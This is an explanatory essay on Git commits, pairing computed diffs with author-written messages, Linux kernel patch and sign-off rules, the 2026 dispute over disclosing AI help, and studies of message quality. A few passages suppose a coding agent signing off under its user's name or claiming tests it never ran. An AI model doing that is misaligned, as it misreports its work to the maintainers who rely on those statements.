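# Commits as a pairing of computed diffs and written messages, and whether the pairing works for AI agents' tasks

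## What a commit records and what its author writes

Version control systems are programs that keep the history of a set of files. MIT's course notes *Version Control and Git* describe that history as a series of snapshots, each containing the entire state of a folder and metadata such as who created the snapshot and a message about it. Programmers use the history to look up old versions, to find out why a colleague made a change, and to work on several lines of development at once. Most of them use Git. A repository is a project's files together with their history. GitHub, a site that hosts Git repositories, has more than 420 million of them, according to *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma and Kancherla, 2025).

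A commit is a saved version of the files in a repository. It contains the files, a link to the previous version (the parent), the author's name, dates, and a free-text message in which the author says what the commit changes and why. Software can compute a diff, which is a list of the differences between any two saved versions. People who look up a commit usually see the message and the diff together.

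Suppose a web service accepts video uploads and gives up on any that take longer than 30 seconds. A programmer, Ana, raises the limit to 60 and commits the change. Without its header, the commit looks like this on screen:

```
Raise upload timeout to 60 seconds

Large videos sent over mobile connections take about 45 seconds
and failed at the old limit. Retrying did not help, because each
retry starts the upload again from zero.

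diff --git a/settings.py b/settings.py
index 5c1e0d2..b83f7a9 100644
--- a/settings.py
+++ b/settings.py
@@ -12,7 +12,7 @@
 MAX_UPLOAD_MB = 200
 ALLOWED_TYPES = ["mp4", "mov"]
 UPLOAD_RETRIES = 2
-UPLOAD_TIMEOUT_SECONDS = 30
+UPLOAD_TIMEOUT_SECONDS = 60
 UPLOAD_FOLDER = "/srv/uploads"
 THUMBNAIL_WIDTH = 320
 THUMBNAIL_HEIGHT = 180
```

Ana wrote everything above the line that starts with "diff", and Git computed everything from there down. A minus sign marks a removed line, and a plus sign marks an added one. Unmarked lines are context, three on each side by default. The numbers between the "@@" marks give the position, which here is seven lines starting at line 12 in both versions. The first line of the message is its title. Some messages end with trailers, which are structured lines such as "Signed-off-by: Name" that programs can extract.

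A branch is a name that points to a commit and moves to each new commit made on it, so people can work apart from the main version. A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into another branch. It has its own title and description, and other people can review it before accepting it. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. A coding agent edits files and runs programs, and often writes the commit message and the pull request's description too.

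### The commit object

Git stores a commit as a short piece of text. Here is the one for the timeout change, with invented and shortened IDs, on the assumption that a colleague of Ana's applied her change to the project a day after she wrote it:

```
tree 8d41f0c
parent 27ab9e3
author Ana Lima <ana@example.com> 1780308000 +0000
committer Tom Berg <tom@example.com> 1780394400 +0000

Raise upload timeout to 60 seconds

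Large videos sent over mobile connections take about 45 seconds
...
```

The *tree* line identifies the snapshot. A tree is Git's listing of a directory, with the name, type and ID of each item in it, and a separate object (a "blob") holds the contents of each file. Storing a snapshot for every commit usually wastes little space, because Git reuses the blobs of unchanged files. In an example from Git's description of its data model, a commit that changes two files in a repository of 1,000 creates two new blobs and points to the existing ones for the other 998. Ana's commit needs one new blob, for `settings.py`, and a new tree that lists it.

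The *parent* line contains the ID of the previous commit. The first commit in a repository has no parent, and a merge, which joins two or more lines of work, has a parent for each.

The next two lines name the author, who originally wrote the work, and the committer, who last applied it, as the *Pro Git* chapter *Viewing the Commit History* explains. The two lines are usually identical when someone commits her own work to her own copy. The long number is a time in seconds since the start of 1970, followed by the offset from universal time, so Ana's line stands for 10:00 on 1 June 2026. The last part of the object is the message, which follows a blank line.

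The commit's own ID is missing from this list because Git calculates it from the rest. *Pro Git* walks through the calculation by hand. Git takes the text of the object, puts a header in front of it (the object's type, its size and a null byte), and runs the result through a hash function, SHA-1, which turns input of any length into 40 hexadecimal characters:

ID = SHA-1("commit " + size + null byte + text of the object)

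Changing one character of the input produces a different ID. The tree's ID is a hash of a listing that includes the files' hashes, and the parent's ID is a hash of text that includes its own parent's ID. One commit ID therefore identifies the exact contents of every file in the snapshot and every commit that led up to it. If someone changed a comma in a file in a three-year-old commit, that commit and all its descendants would have different IDs.

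*Pro Git* concludes that nobody can change a file's contents without Git detecting it. This is true only if there is an old ID to compare with. Someone who controls a repository can write a new history and move the branch to it, but they cannot give the new history the old IDs, so anyone with an earlier copy will see that the history changed.

The chain of parents also establishes the order of commits without relying on a clock. Each commit contains its parent's ID, which nobody can compute until the parent's contents are final, so the parent must have come first. The order of the commits may still differ from the order of the work, because an author can use Git's interactive rebase to reorder, combine, split or drop commits before sharing them.

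### Snapshots stored, differences computed

Git stores each commit as a snapshot of the project's files and computes a diff against the parent's snapshot only when a user asks to see the commit. Because commits appear on screen as diffs, people often think Git stores them that way. Some older systems, such as CVS and Subversion, do keep a set of files and a list of the changes made to each one over time. GitHub's *Commits are snapshots, not diffs* (2020) attributes much of Git's reputation for being confusing to this misconception, especially where people use commands that rewrite history.

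Five hundred nearly identical copies of a 10,000-line file would take up a lot of disk space, so Git compresses its objects into packfiles, which can store one version of a file as a difference from another. Julia Evans makes this point in *Do we think of git commits as diffs, snapshots, or histories?* (2024) and grants that people who suspect Git uses diffs internally are "kind of" right. But Git uses these differences for compression, and they are not the diff from the previous commit that a reader sees. Git never has to replay 10,000 changes to reconstruct a version, and it can fetch a commit from a million commits ago as quickly as yesterday's.

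The diff is useful for checking a change mainly because it is computed rather than written. If Ana had also deleted a security check in `settings.py`, the diff would show the deletion whether or not she mentioned it, remembered it or knew about it. A complete diff is also exact, in the strict sense that applying it to the old files produces the new ones.

The same change can be shown as different diffs, depending on how Git matches up the lines of the two files. Git's *diff-algorithm-option* lists four algorithms for this: myers (the default), minimal, patience and histogram. A blog post, *git diff setup* (2021), gives a small example in which the choice matters. A file has seven lines: two of a's, two of b's, two of c's, and finally "abc". In the new version, "abc" has moved to the top. The shortest diff adds one line at the top and removes one at the bottom. The patience algorithm, which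 looks for lines that occur only once and lines up the rest around them, keeps "abc" in place and shows the other six lines as removed from above it and added below. Both diffs are correct, but a reviewer would much prefer the first. On real code the patience diff is often the better one, and *git diff setup* finds that histogram generally does better than the default.

Git has to infer renames, because a commit has no field for a file's previous name. One snapshot contains the old name and the next contains the new one. According to Git's documentation of its diff machinery, rename detection compares files that disappeared with files that appeared, and reports a rename if their contents are similar enough, by default at least 50%. A preliminary step favours files that kept their name but moved to another directory, which can produce the wrong match. If `docs/ext.txt` disappears and `docs/config/ext.txt`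 appears, Git may pair the two even though a new `docs/ext.md` is more similar to the old file. If a programmer renames a file and rewrites most of it, Git will show a deletion and an unrelated new file. These errors don't alter the contents of either snapshot, but they can mislead a reader about what changed.

For a file that is not text, such as an image or a compiled program, Git by default reports only that the two versions differ. An option described in Git's *diff-options.txt* adds an encoded form of the change that a program can apply but a person cannot usefully read. The plain diff format that many other tools share leaves out still more, including permission bits, copies and renames, changes in binary files, and the creation or deletion of empty files, according to the help text of Mercurial, another version control system. Git and Mercurial both have extended formats that record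 these details. Even so, a line-by-line diff shows very little about a change to a spreadsheet or a photograph.

### What the author declares

Git takes the names in a commit from the user's settings and does not check them. The Git manual page for the commit command describes the personal name as a convention that "has no effect on authentication". Scott Chacon, who wrote the signing section of *Pro Git*, shows in *signing commits in git explained* that anyone could commit under his name with three commands. The first sets the author's email to his address, the second sets the author's name to "Scott Chacon", and the third makes the commit.

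GitHub links a commit to a user's account and profile by matching the email address in the commit. Sharma and Kancherla point out that the address only has to be present, so the link doesn't verify the author even though it appears to. They describe an attacker who copies a victim's address from a public repository and commits under it. GitHub then displays the victim as the author, and the commit appears in neither person's activity overview. In 2021, attackers pushed malicious commits to the source repository of the programming language PHP under the names of legitimate users.

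Dates are no more reliable, since they come from the computer's clock unless the user sets them. According to the manual, the `--date` option accepts even "yesterday" and "last Friday at noon", so a commit can easily have an earlier date than its parent.

Git checks almost nothing about the message. By default, the commit command rejects an empty message or a commit whose files are identical to its parent's, though options can override both checks. Another option shows the diff below the message while the author is writing, as a reminder of what the commit contains, but Git never compares the two. A user can also amend a commit's files and keep the old message (`--amend --no-edit`), even if it no longer matches the diff. *Rewriting History*, another chapter of *Pro Git*, says that authors who substantially change a commit's content should "almost certainly" update the message too, but Git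 does not enforce this.

Trailers are part of the message and, like the rest of it, are declarations. The meaning of a "Signed-off-by" line depends on the project; it may certify that the committer has the right to submit the work under the project's licence. It is not a cryptographic signature. A commit has no field that distinguishes a message typed by a person from one generated by an agent, but some projects ask for a trailer to mark the difference.

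### What a signature adds, and what happens when a message changes

A cryptographic signature ties a commit to a key. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public one. When Ana signs, Git passes the text of the commit object to an outside program, which computes a signature with her private key, and Git stores the result in an extra field of the commit. Anyone with her public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. The text includes the IDs of the tree and the parent commit, the names, the dates and the message. Because the IDs are hashes that depend on all the files and the earlier history, the signature covers those too.

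Signing a commit does not make the names on it true. Git's documentation of signature formats includes a signed commit whose author is "A U Thor" and whose committer is "C O Mitter". The checking program reports a good signature from "Eris Discordia", but warns that nothing shows that the key belongs to its supposed owner. Someone has to decide whose key it is and whether it fits the name on the commit. GitHub does part of this work by letting users register their keys and putting a "Verified" badge on commits whose signatures check out. Users can also turn on vigilant mode, described in GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits*, which labels unsigned commits under their names "Unverified" instead of leaving them unlabeled.

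When GitHub verifies a commit's signature, it also stores a record with the time of the check. According to GitHub's *about commit signature verification*, nobody can edit that record, and it persists even after the signer revokes the key or leaves the organisation. The record therefore shows that the commit existed by that time, whatever date its author entered.

Few commits are signed. Sharma and Kancherla examined five years of commits in 60 popular GitHub repositories and found that about 10% were verified, with 28% in security projects and under 3% in machine learning projects. They excluded commits by bots and commits made through GitHub's website, which GitHub signs itself, so the figure describes what developers do on their own machines. For most of these commits, the author's name is whatever the settings contained.

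Because the message is part of the hashed text, nobody can edit it in place. If Ana wants to change "about 45 seconds" to "about 50 seconds", Git writes a second commit with the same tree, the same parent and the new wording, and moves the branch to it. The diff stays the same, but the ID changes and an old signature would no longer match. Any commits built on the first version also need rewriting, since each contains the ID of the one before. The original stays in her local repository for a time, reachable through a log of where the branch has pointed. Once that log entry expires, Git may delete the original commit.

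*Pro Git* tells users to treat work as final once they have pushed it (uploaded it to a shared repository), because changing a commit after that leaves colleagues with two versions of it. Before pushing, an author can reword a message as often as she likes without anyone else knowing. A pull request's description is stored on the hosting site, outside the commits, so its author can revise it at any time without changing any commit IDs.

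### Which half answers which question

The diff shows that one number in `settings.py` went from 30 to 60 and that nothing else in the repository changed. It does not show that uploads now succeed, because another server in front of the service might still cut connections off at 30 seconds.

The reason for the change appears only in the message. A reader can't infer the slow mobile connections or the figure of 45 seconds from `60`, and one who doubts that figure has to ask Ana or measure it. The message is also the only record that she experimented with retries and gave up on them, because an abandoned attempt leaves nothing in the final snapshot. If she hadn't written it down, the next person to look at the problem might well try retries again.

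Whether anyone checked the change is harder, and here the two halves can conflict. Ana's message is silent about testing. Suppose she adds one sentence:

```
Add a test for a 45-second upload.
```

The diff changes a single settings file and contains no test. A reader who compares it with the message will notice this message-code inconsistency, a mismatch between a message or description and the diff. Git doesn't compare the two. It accepts the commit, computes a valid ID from data that includes the false sentence, and will add a valid signature if Ana asks for one. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a test that she wrote but forgot to include or put in the next commit, but the reader at least knows to ask her about the missing test.

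Now suppose she writes this instead:

```
Tested with a 45-second upload from a phone.
```

This time the diff doesn't help, because trying out an upload changes no file in the repository. To check the sentence, a reader needs a record of the activity itself: the server's log, the output of an automated test run or, if an agent did the work, the session transcript, which records the run's prompts, replies and tool calls. The commit object has no field for any of these, though some newer tools store the transcript alongside the commit.

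## What projects require of commits and their messages

Git leaves the message almost entirely to the author, so projects write their own rules. Because every reader can already see the diff, the information these rules require in messages is good evidence of what maintainers have looked for in diffs and failed to find. It is weaker evidence of what contributors write, which researchers have measured separately.

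### The Linux kernel's patch rules

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, submit most changes by email. Each email, called a patch, contains a commit's message and diff. It goes to a public mailing list and to the maintainers, who each look after one part of the kernel and decide which changes to accept. The kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* presents its advice as suggestions that improve the chances of acceptance, but a maintainer can reject a patch because of its message alone.

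Contributors should describe the problem before the change. Whether they send a one-line fix or 5,000 lines of new code, they have to convince a reviewer that the problem behind it is worth solving. They should mention what users notice, such as a crash or a freeze, because people who maintain older kernels have to choose which individual fixes to apply. Anyone who claims that a change saves time or memory should give numbers and say what the change makes worse. Contributors should then describe the change in plain English, in enough detail for a reviewer to check that the code does what they intended. A reviewer who doesn't know the intention will probably miss code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing.

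If Ana's project worked like the kernel, her timeout change would arrive as an email like this:

```
Subject: [PATCH] upload: raise timeout to 60 seconds

Large videos take about 45 seconds to upload over mobile connections
and fail at the current 30-second limit. Retrying does not help because
each retry starts the upload over.

Raise the limit to 60 seconds.

Signed-off-by: Ana Lima <ana@example.com>
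---
I have not tested this with the proxy in front of the service.

 settings.py | 2 +-
 1 file changed, 1 insertion(+), 1 deletion(-)

diff --git a/settings.py b/settings.py
...
```

The subject and the text above the three dashes become the commit message, which kernel developers call the changelog. Git discards the text between the dashes and the diff when a maintainer applies the patch, so authors use that space for remarks to reviewers. For a series of patches, they also write a cover letter, a separate email that introduces the series and is not part of any commit. Kernel developers spent much of 2026 arguing about where in a patch email or cover letter authors should mention the use of AI.

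The rules about wording are fairly old. gem5, a computer hardware simulator, hosts a copy of the guide from Linux 4.9, released in 2016. That guide already tells authors to write in the imperative ("make xyzzy do frotz"), as if giving orders to the code, and to make each description self-contained. Maintainers will not piece a description together from earlier versions of a patch, and some reviewers never received those versions. Links to a bug report or discussion are welcome if they point to an archive where they will keep working.

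### One logical change per commit

The kernel's developers want atomic commits, each of which makes one logical change. A bug fix and a speed improvement to the same driver (the code that operates a particular device) belong in two patches. A single change that touches fifty files, such as renaming a function everywhere, belongs in one. The rule concerns a commit's purpose, not how many files or lines it changes. According to the kernel's guide, a patch probably needs splitting if its message is getting long.

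Suppose Ana also widens the thumbnails from 320 to 480 pixels while she has `settings.py` open, and commits both edits together. The result is a tangled commit, one that mixes unrelated changes. A reviewer now has to work out which of the two lines the explanation about mobile connections applies to. That is easy here, but it would be hard in a commit that changed two hundred lines. Experiments have tested how much splitting such commits helps.

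Undoing the change becomes harder too. `git revert` creates a new commit that applies an earlier commit's diff backwards. If the longer timeout exhausts the server's memory, a colleague who reverts Ana's tangled commit to restore the shorter timeout will also shrink the thumbnails, perhaps without noticing.

Searching for the origin of a fault depends most heavily on small commits. When a program worked in one version and fails in a later one, `git bisect` picks a commit about halfway between them, and the user tests it to see whether the fault was already there. Each test rules out about half the remaining commits, so a search through N commits takes about log₂ N tests. Developers had made 18,533 non-merge commits for Linux 7.3 by its seventh release candidate, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), which relays figures from the news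 site LWN. Finding one of those commits by bisection takes about 15 tests, or five hours at twenty minutes a test. Testing all of them at that rate would take more than eight months.

At the end of the search, the user knows which commit introduced the fault. Finding the fault within that commit is quick if it changed four lines, but slow if it changed two thousand lines for six different reasons, because Git can't narrow the search further. The method also needs a working program at every step, so kernel developers must make sure the kernel builds and runs after each patch in a series. This takes extra work and often means arranging the commits in an order that has little to do with how the author wrote them.

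Projects disagree about how far to split changes. Kernel contributors who change an internal interface and add a driver that uses it should put the two in separate patches. In its published guide, Google advises its engineers to include a use of a new interface in the change that introduces it, because reviewers can't judge an interface that nothing calls yet. Kernel reviewers receive the whole series at once and can read the driver patch while judging the interface patch, so the two practices differ less than the rules suggest.

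### Conventional Commits

The kernel's message rules are for human readers. Conventional Commits, a specification that grew out of the conventions of the web framework Angular, adds a short label that programs can process. The title of a message takes the form `type(scope): description`, where the scope is optional and names a part of the project. A body and trailers may follow. Ana's message would become:

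```
fix(upload): raise timeout to 60 seconds

Large videos sent over mobile connections take about 45 seconds
and failed at the old limit.

Refs: #482
```

Projects commonly use ten commit types: `feat` for a new capability, `fix` for a repair, `perf`, `refactor`, `style`, `docs`, `test`, `build`, `ci` for the scripts that test and deploy the software, and `chore` for other changes. Developers add a `BREAKING CHANGE` footer to warn that programs relying on the old behaviour may stop working.

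Two kinds of automation use these labels. Release tools collect the titles since the last release, sort them by type and produce a list of changes for users. They can also choose the next version number under semantic versioning, a scheme in which each of three numbers has a fixed meaning. After version 2.4.1, a release that contains only fixes becomes 2.4.2, one with a new feature becomes 2.5.0, and one with a breaking change becomes 3.0.0. Other programs update a project's dependencies automatically and use these version numbers to decide which updates are safe to install.

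The release tool relies on the author's label and doesn't examine the diff. Suppose Ana renames `UPLOAD_TIMEOUT_SECONDS` to `UPLOAD_TIMEOUT` in the same commit and still labels it `fix`. Any program that looks up the old name will now fail. The tool will publish the change as 2.4.2 anyway, and other people's software may install it overnight. Tools such as commitlint reject titles in the wrong format, but they would accept "fix(upload): raise timeout" on a commit that lowers the timeout.

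Even when a developer uses `fix` honestly, it shows only that they meant to repair something. There may have been no fault, the repair may not work, or it may have introduced a new fault. Developers also have trouble choosing a type. Users whose uploads failed would see Ana's longer timeout as a repair, but a colleague who thought the 30-second limit was deliberate could reasonably call it a feature.

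### Reviewing the message with the diff

Kernel reviewers get the message and the diff in one email and reply line by line, so they can object to a sentence of the description as easily as to a line of code. A satisfied reviewer may offer a "Reviewed-by" trailer. Under the kernel's rules, the trailer means the reviewer has examined the patch, considers it a worthwhile change and knows of no problem that should keep it out. It does not guarantee that the patch will achieve its stated purpose.

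Google's guide tells reviewers to read the description first and decide whether the change should happen at all, then look at the most important part of the code, and then at the rest. It asks authors to explain what they are changing and why, since future readers will search for the change by its description, and gives "Fix bug" as an example of a bad description. Authors should also reread the description before submitting, because code often changes a good deal during review and the description may no longer fit.

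*Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes a review bot called Sashiko and a budget for using Meta's models to review kernel patches and to write and edit commit messages. Developers run several models on each patch to filter out invented findings. Editing with a model can make an author's explanation easier to follow. But if a model writes the whole message from the diff, it cannot give the slow mobile connections as the reason for the change unless somebody supplies that information, and the reason is the first thing the kernel's rules require.

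### Signing off

A diff also cannot show where code came from. A function copied from a former employer looks like any other function. In 2003 the software company SCO sued IBM, alleging that code SCO owned had ended up in Linux. The following year the kernel's developers adopted the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that contributors accept by adding a "Signed-off-by" trailer with their name and email address.

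Someone who signs off certifies one of three things: that they wrote the contribution, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence; that they based it on earlier work whose licence allows this; or that they are passing it on unchanged from someone who certified the same. They also accept that the record of the contribution, including their name, will stay public indefinitely.

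Sign-offs accumulate as a patch moves towards the main version. If Ana sends her change to Tom and he applies it, he adds his own line below hers, so a reader can see who handled the patch and in what order. The sign-offs give the project a named person it can hold to a definite statement, though they don't prove that the code is Ana's.

### What the kernel's developers require of AI agents

An agent cannot give that assurance. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, which shipped with Linux 7.0 in April 2026, forbids agents to add a Signed-off-by line, on the grounds that only humans can legally certify the DCO. The person submitting the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that its licence is compatible with the kernel's, sign off personally and take full responsibility.

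This rule depends on agents and their users following it voluntarily, because an agent working on Ana's computer could sign off as Ana, and nobody could tell the line from one she had added herself. Under the rule, Ana is still answerable if she submits a patch that turns out to be bad, even if the agent wrote it.

By August 2026 the document also had a procedure for agents that look for bugs. Unless the bug is trivial, the agent must first try to write a reproducer, a program that triggers the bug, and must stop if the bug isn't real. It must then write a fix, build the kernel and confirm that the fix works, either with the reproducer or by repeating the whole analysis. It commits the fix with a message that describes the problem and the solution and includes a "Fixes" trailer, which identifies the commit that introduced the bug. The agent must leave it to a person to send the fix.

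If the agent could not build or test the fix, or could not produce a reproducer, it must say so explicitly. The stated reason is that maintainers "currently waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes". The diff can't confirm a statement about testing, as with Ana's upload from a phone. But an admission that nobody tested a fix is easy to believe, because it makes the patch less likely to be accepted. A claim that testing succeeded needs more support, and a maintainer can infer little from silence unless most agents obey the rule.

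### The dispute over the Assisted-by trailer

The first version of the document also asked contributors to disclose their use of AI in a trailer naming the agent, the model and any specialised analysis tools. The example was "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse", where coccinelle and sparse are code-checking programs. The patch *docs: add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst* added this duty to the kernel's main patch guide, with a warning that omitting the trailer might impede acceptance.

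Some developers had wanted the disclosure somewhere other than a trailer from the start. In the discussion of a 2025 proposal, *docs: submitting-patches: (AI?) Tool disclosure tag*, Konstantin Ryabitsev argued that the disclosure belonged in the cover letter. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads the project, had doubted the need for a special trailer and thought the body of the message would do, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

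On 1 July 2026 the maintainer Christian Brauner proposed, in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, to shorten the trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). He argued that naming the model gave proprietary software companies free advertising and gave reviewers little or no useful information, and that reviewers would still know from the short form to look carefully. Theodore Ts'o, whom Carvalho Chehab (2026) quotes in a reply, agreed because some developers use unreleased models whose names they may not be allowed to publish.

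Other developers thought the short form left out the one thing they wanted to know, how the author had used the model. One of them suggested adding comments ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Stoakes (2026) quotes Laurent Pinchart as saying that most people in the thread considered how the model was used the most important information. Ryabitsev had taught his agent to write a similar note, "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", and found it easy to do.

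Brauner doubted that anyone would apply such a scheme consistently across the kernel. In the exchange to which Pinchart (2026) replied, he also called the trailer noise, because he saw no reason to keep information in the permanent history if it mattered mainly during review. He preferred to let the maintainers of each part of the kernel set their own rules. Pinchart also saw little value in the trailer, but he wanted authors to disclose AI use in the cover letter or below the three dashes. Vlastimil Babka pointed out, in a message that Stoakes answered, that nobody could enforce the rule, because a contributor who left out the trailer could deny having used a model.

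Jeff Layton's patch *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026) would have ended the requirement that month. Layton thought the data were flawed and the purpose of collecting them was unclear. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, objected in the same thread that the trailer was already useful for many patches in his areas. A supporter of the trailer added that a standard line is easier to spot and search for than a vague paragraph in a cover letter. But the trailer had no agreed meaning. One participant asked how much help should count and listed cases, starting with an author who had a model write the whole patch in one go.

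Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, circulated a revised version of Brauner's patch on 22 July. He was nervous about applying it without a consensus, and reported that at least one maintainer was stripping the trailer from patches before accepting them. He asked whether the shorter form would end that practice. By August the kernel documentation specified only "Assisted-by: LLM", and listing analysis tools was optional.

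The compromise lasted about two months. On 8 October, about thirty kernel developers met in Prague for the annual Maintainers Summit and agreed to drop the trailer. Linux Stans reports that only 1,884 of the 18,533 commits for Linux 7.3, about 10%, carried it. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet because they feared a backlash. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors now use language models.

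If Airlie's guess also holds for patches, and nobody added the trailer to a patch made without AI, then about 89% of the patches without the trailer had AI help too. Reviewers learned almost nothing from a missing trailer. Because the trailer identified only authors who were willing to say they had used a model, it was a rather poor guide to the patches that most needed suspicion. Thomas Gleixner half-joked that a "Not-assisted-by" trailer would be more useful, and Arnd Bergmann said such a trailer would help him decide whom to spend time helping.

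Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin posted the patch to remove the requirement the next day, and that Kroah-Hartman now supported it. Pinchart objected that the project should set clear expectations even if some contributors ignored them. Torvalds replied that developers might as well give up compilers and write in assembly language to prove that they understood their programs. He expects people to understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. His reply is a better argument against banning AI than against Pinchart's position, since Pinchart had mainly asked for disclosure.

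That same week Torvalds posted a series of patches written with the coding agent Claude Code. According to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), he said the agent had written the implementation, the tests and the first documentation, and had reviewed the code under his direction, while he ran the benchmarks himself. Pinchart wanted everyone to give this kind of account. Reviewers then found a race condition in the code, a fault that depends on the timing of two operations.

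By early November the Linux kernel documentation no longer mentioned the trailer in its rules for AI assistants. The rules still ban agents from signing off, hold the submitter fully responsible and require untested fixes to be declared. The documentation also still includes *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, which covers patches with a meaningful amount of content that no person in the chain of sign-offs wrote. Under those guidelines, authors should still mention in the changelog if a tool found the problem that a patch addresses. Maintainers still want to know how a patch came about, and participants at the summit suggested explaining this in the cover letter.

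Reviewers lose little by this move because they read the cover letter anyway, but people who study the history later lose more. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, argues that nobody will easily be able to tell whether a serious defect came from AI-generated code. It also argues that the missing record could make the kernel's licence unenforceable in the United States, where authors who claim copyright in partly AI-generated work must disclose which parts a machine produced, though LPAR concedes that the law is unsettled. The commit history was never a reliable record of AI use, since most AI-assisted patches probably lacked the trailer even when it was compulsory.

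Three other projects have chosen different rules, which are as hard to enforce as the kernel's. Kubernetes, which manages software across many computers, requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids listing an AI as co-author or using an "Assisted-by" trailer, according to an LWN report that Pinchart quotes. It's FOSS describes stricter policies at two operating system projects: Gentoo banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and NetBSD accepts them only with written approval from its core developers.

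## What studies of human commit histories find

Project rules show what maintainers want from commit messages, and researchers sample and classify commits from public repositories to find out what the messages actually contain. Most of these commits date from before coding agents were common, so the results can serve as a human baseline for judging agents.

A commit message can be missing, incomplete or false. The message for Ana's tangled commit, with its longer timeout and wider thumbnails, would be missing if it were empty or contained only a word like "changes". It would be incomplete if it omitted the reason for the longer timeout or didn't mention the thumbnails, and false if it described a test she never added. Many studies count some of these faults together as low quality, though they affect readers differently. Readers can see that a message is missing and look for the explanation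 elsewhere, but they may believe a false message and not look further.

### Messages without a "what" or a "why"

*What Makes a Good Commit Message?* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines a good message as one that contains a "what", which summarises the change, and a "why", which explains the need for it. The researchers based this definition on 46 papers, a selection of online guides and the views of 30 experienced developers, about 93% of whom thought a message should include both.

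The sample came from five popular Java projects: Spring Boot, Apache Dubbo, OkHttp, JUnit 4 and Retrofit. After removing messages written by bots, the researchers drew 1,649 commits at random and dropped 52 that mixed several changes. Two researchers labelled the remaining 1,597 messages independently, with high agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). As a further check, 30 outside contributors labelled four messages each, and 102 of their 120 labels matched the researchers'.

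On average, about 56% of the messages were good. Another 28% had a "what" without a "why", 12% had a "why" without a "what", and the remaining 4% had neither. The often-quoted figure of 44% is the sum of these last three groups. The share of good messages in the sample ranged from 42% in the worst project to 82% in the best. Messages with neither a "what" nor a "why" included "Polish", "minor changes in test" and "Kent & Erich patch swallowing in Merlin".

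The counting rules were fairly generous. A link to an issue report or pull request counted as a "why", and a message needed no reason if the reason was obvious, as in "fix typo a->an". Among 271 good messages that the researchers examined more closely, 19 gave only a link as the reason, and 49 gave no reason because none seemed necessary. About a quarter of the good messages therefore contained no written reason, and requiring one would reduce the 56% to about 42%. That requirement is too strict for typo fixes, but whether a link should count is debatable.

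Li and Ahmed (2023), in *Commit Message Matters*, found several problems that can keep a link from explaining why a change was made. They built a classifier that uses the linked page as well as the message. Links can also stop working, which is why *18 Million Links in Commit Messages* (2023) recommends permanent ones. If Ana's project moves to a new issue tracker, "Refs: #482" may no longer lead to the issue, which would make her once-complete message incomplete without anyone editing it.

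Very short messages are hard to judge by these criteria. *Improving the Quality of Commit Messages in Students' Projects* (2023) reports that the raters applying them had to settle many cases together, and warns that other raters might reach different results.

Empty messages are easier to count because a program can find them. *On Automatically Generating Commit Messages* cites a study by Dyer and colleagues of more than 23,000 projects, in which 14% of messages were empty. Tian and colleagues, citing the same study, report that another 66% had only a few words and 10% contained normal descriptive English sentences. Tian and colleagues chose active projects where they expected to find good messages, so their 44% is probably lower than the rate in ordinary repositories. The 14% may be too high for projects that use Git, which rejects empty messages by default.

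### Changes over time and the link with faults

Li and Ahmed used their classifier to track message quality over the life of projects and found that overall quality fell while developers believed their messages were getting better. *On the Informativeness of Security Commit Messages* (2026) also finds a decline in GitHub messages about security fixes from 1999 to October 2025. Language models may have written some of the most recent of these messages.

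The decline is not universal. *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel* (2024) covers the kernel's out-of-memory killer, which stops programs when memory runs out. The share of each message devoted to reasons stayed at around 0.6 over the years, and the messages with the lowest shares all dated from 2009 or earlier. The kernel's strict rules for messages may have maintained this standard, but one small component of one project is weak evidence for that.

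Li and Ahmed also report that message quality affects how prone software is to defects. In an earlier study, *The Relationship between Commit Message Detail and Defect Proneness in Java Projects*, Barnett, Gathuru and colleagues (2016) trained models on 342 GitHub repositories to predict which commits would introduce faults. Adding measures of message detail significantly increased the models' explanatory power in 43% to 80% of the systems.

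Neither result shows that writing better messages would prevent faults. A developer in a hurry may write both a vague message and careless code, and rewriting the message would not change the code. A detailed message could also be a sign of a risky change, because people tend to explain risky changes at greater length.

Later papers sometimes claim more than these studies found. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025) cites Li and Ahmed as finding that "low-quality or inconsistent" messages are about 1.5 times more likely to precede changes that introduce bugs. But Li and Ahmed's classifier looked for a "what" and a "why" in the message and its links. It did not compare the message with the diff, so it could not detect inconsistencies between them.

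### How common tangled commits are

Researchers became interested in tangled commits because such commits distort data about bugs. A common way to predict which files will contain bugs is to count the past bug fixes that touched each file. If Ana fixes the upload timeout and tidies up `thumbnails.py` in the same commit, this method counts a bug in `thumbnails.py` even though that file never had one.

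In *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (2013), Herzig and Zeller examined more than 7,000 commits from five open-source Java projects. They considered only commits whose messages cited a resolved issue report, because an outsider can hardly tell whether a change is tangled without knowing its purpose. They read the message and the code, and classified a commit as tangled or atomic only if they had no doubt. One example of a tangled commit has the message "Fixes issue #591", followed by a remark that the commit also contains formatting and cleanup.

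Among 3,047 bug fixes, they classified 298 as tangled and 251 as atomic, and left 2,498 undecided. The tangled share ranged from 7% to 20% across the five projects and was about 10% overall. These are minimum figures, and if every undecided commit were tangled, the overall share would be 92%. Jaxen was the only project in which they could classify every bug fix, and 5 of its 31 (16%) were tangled.

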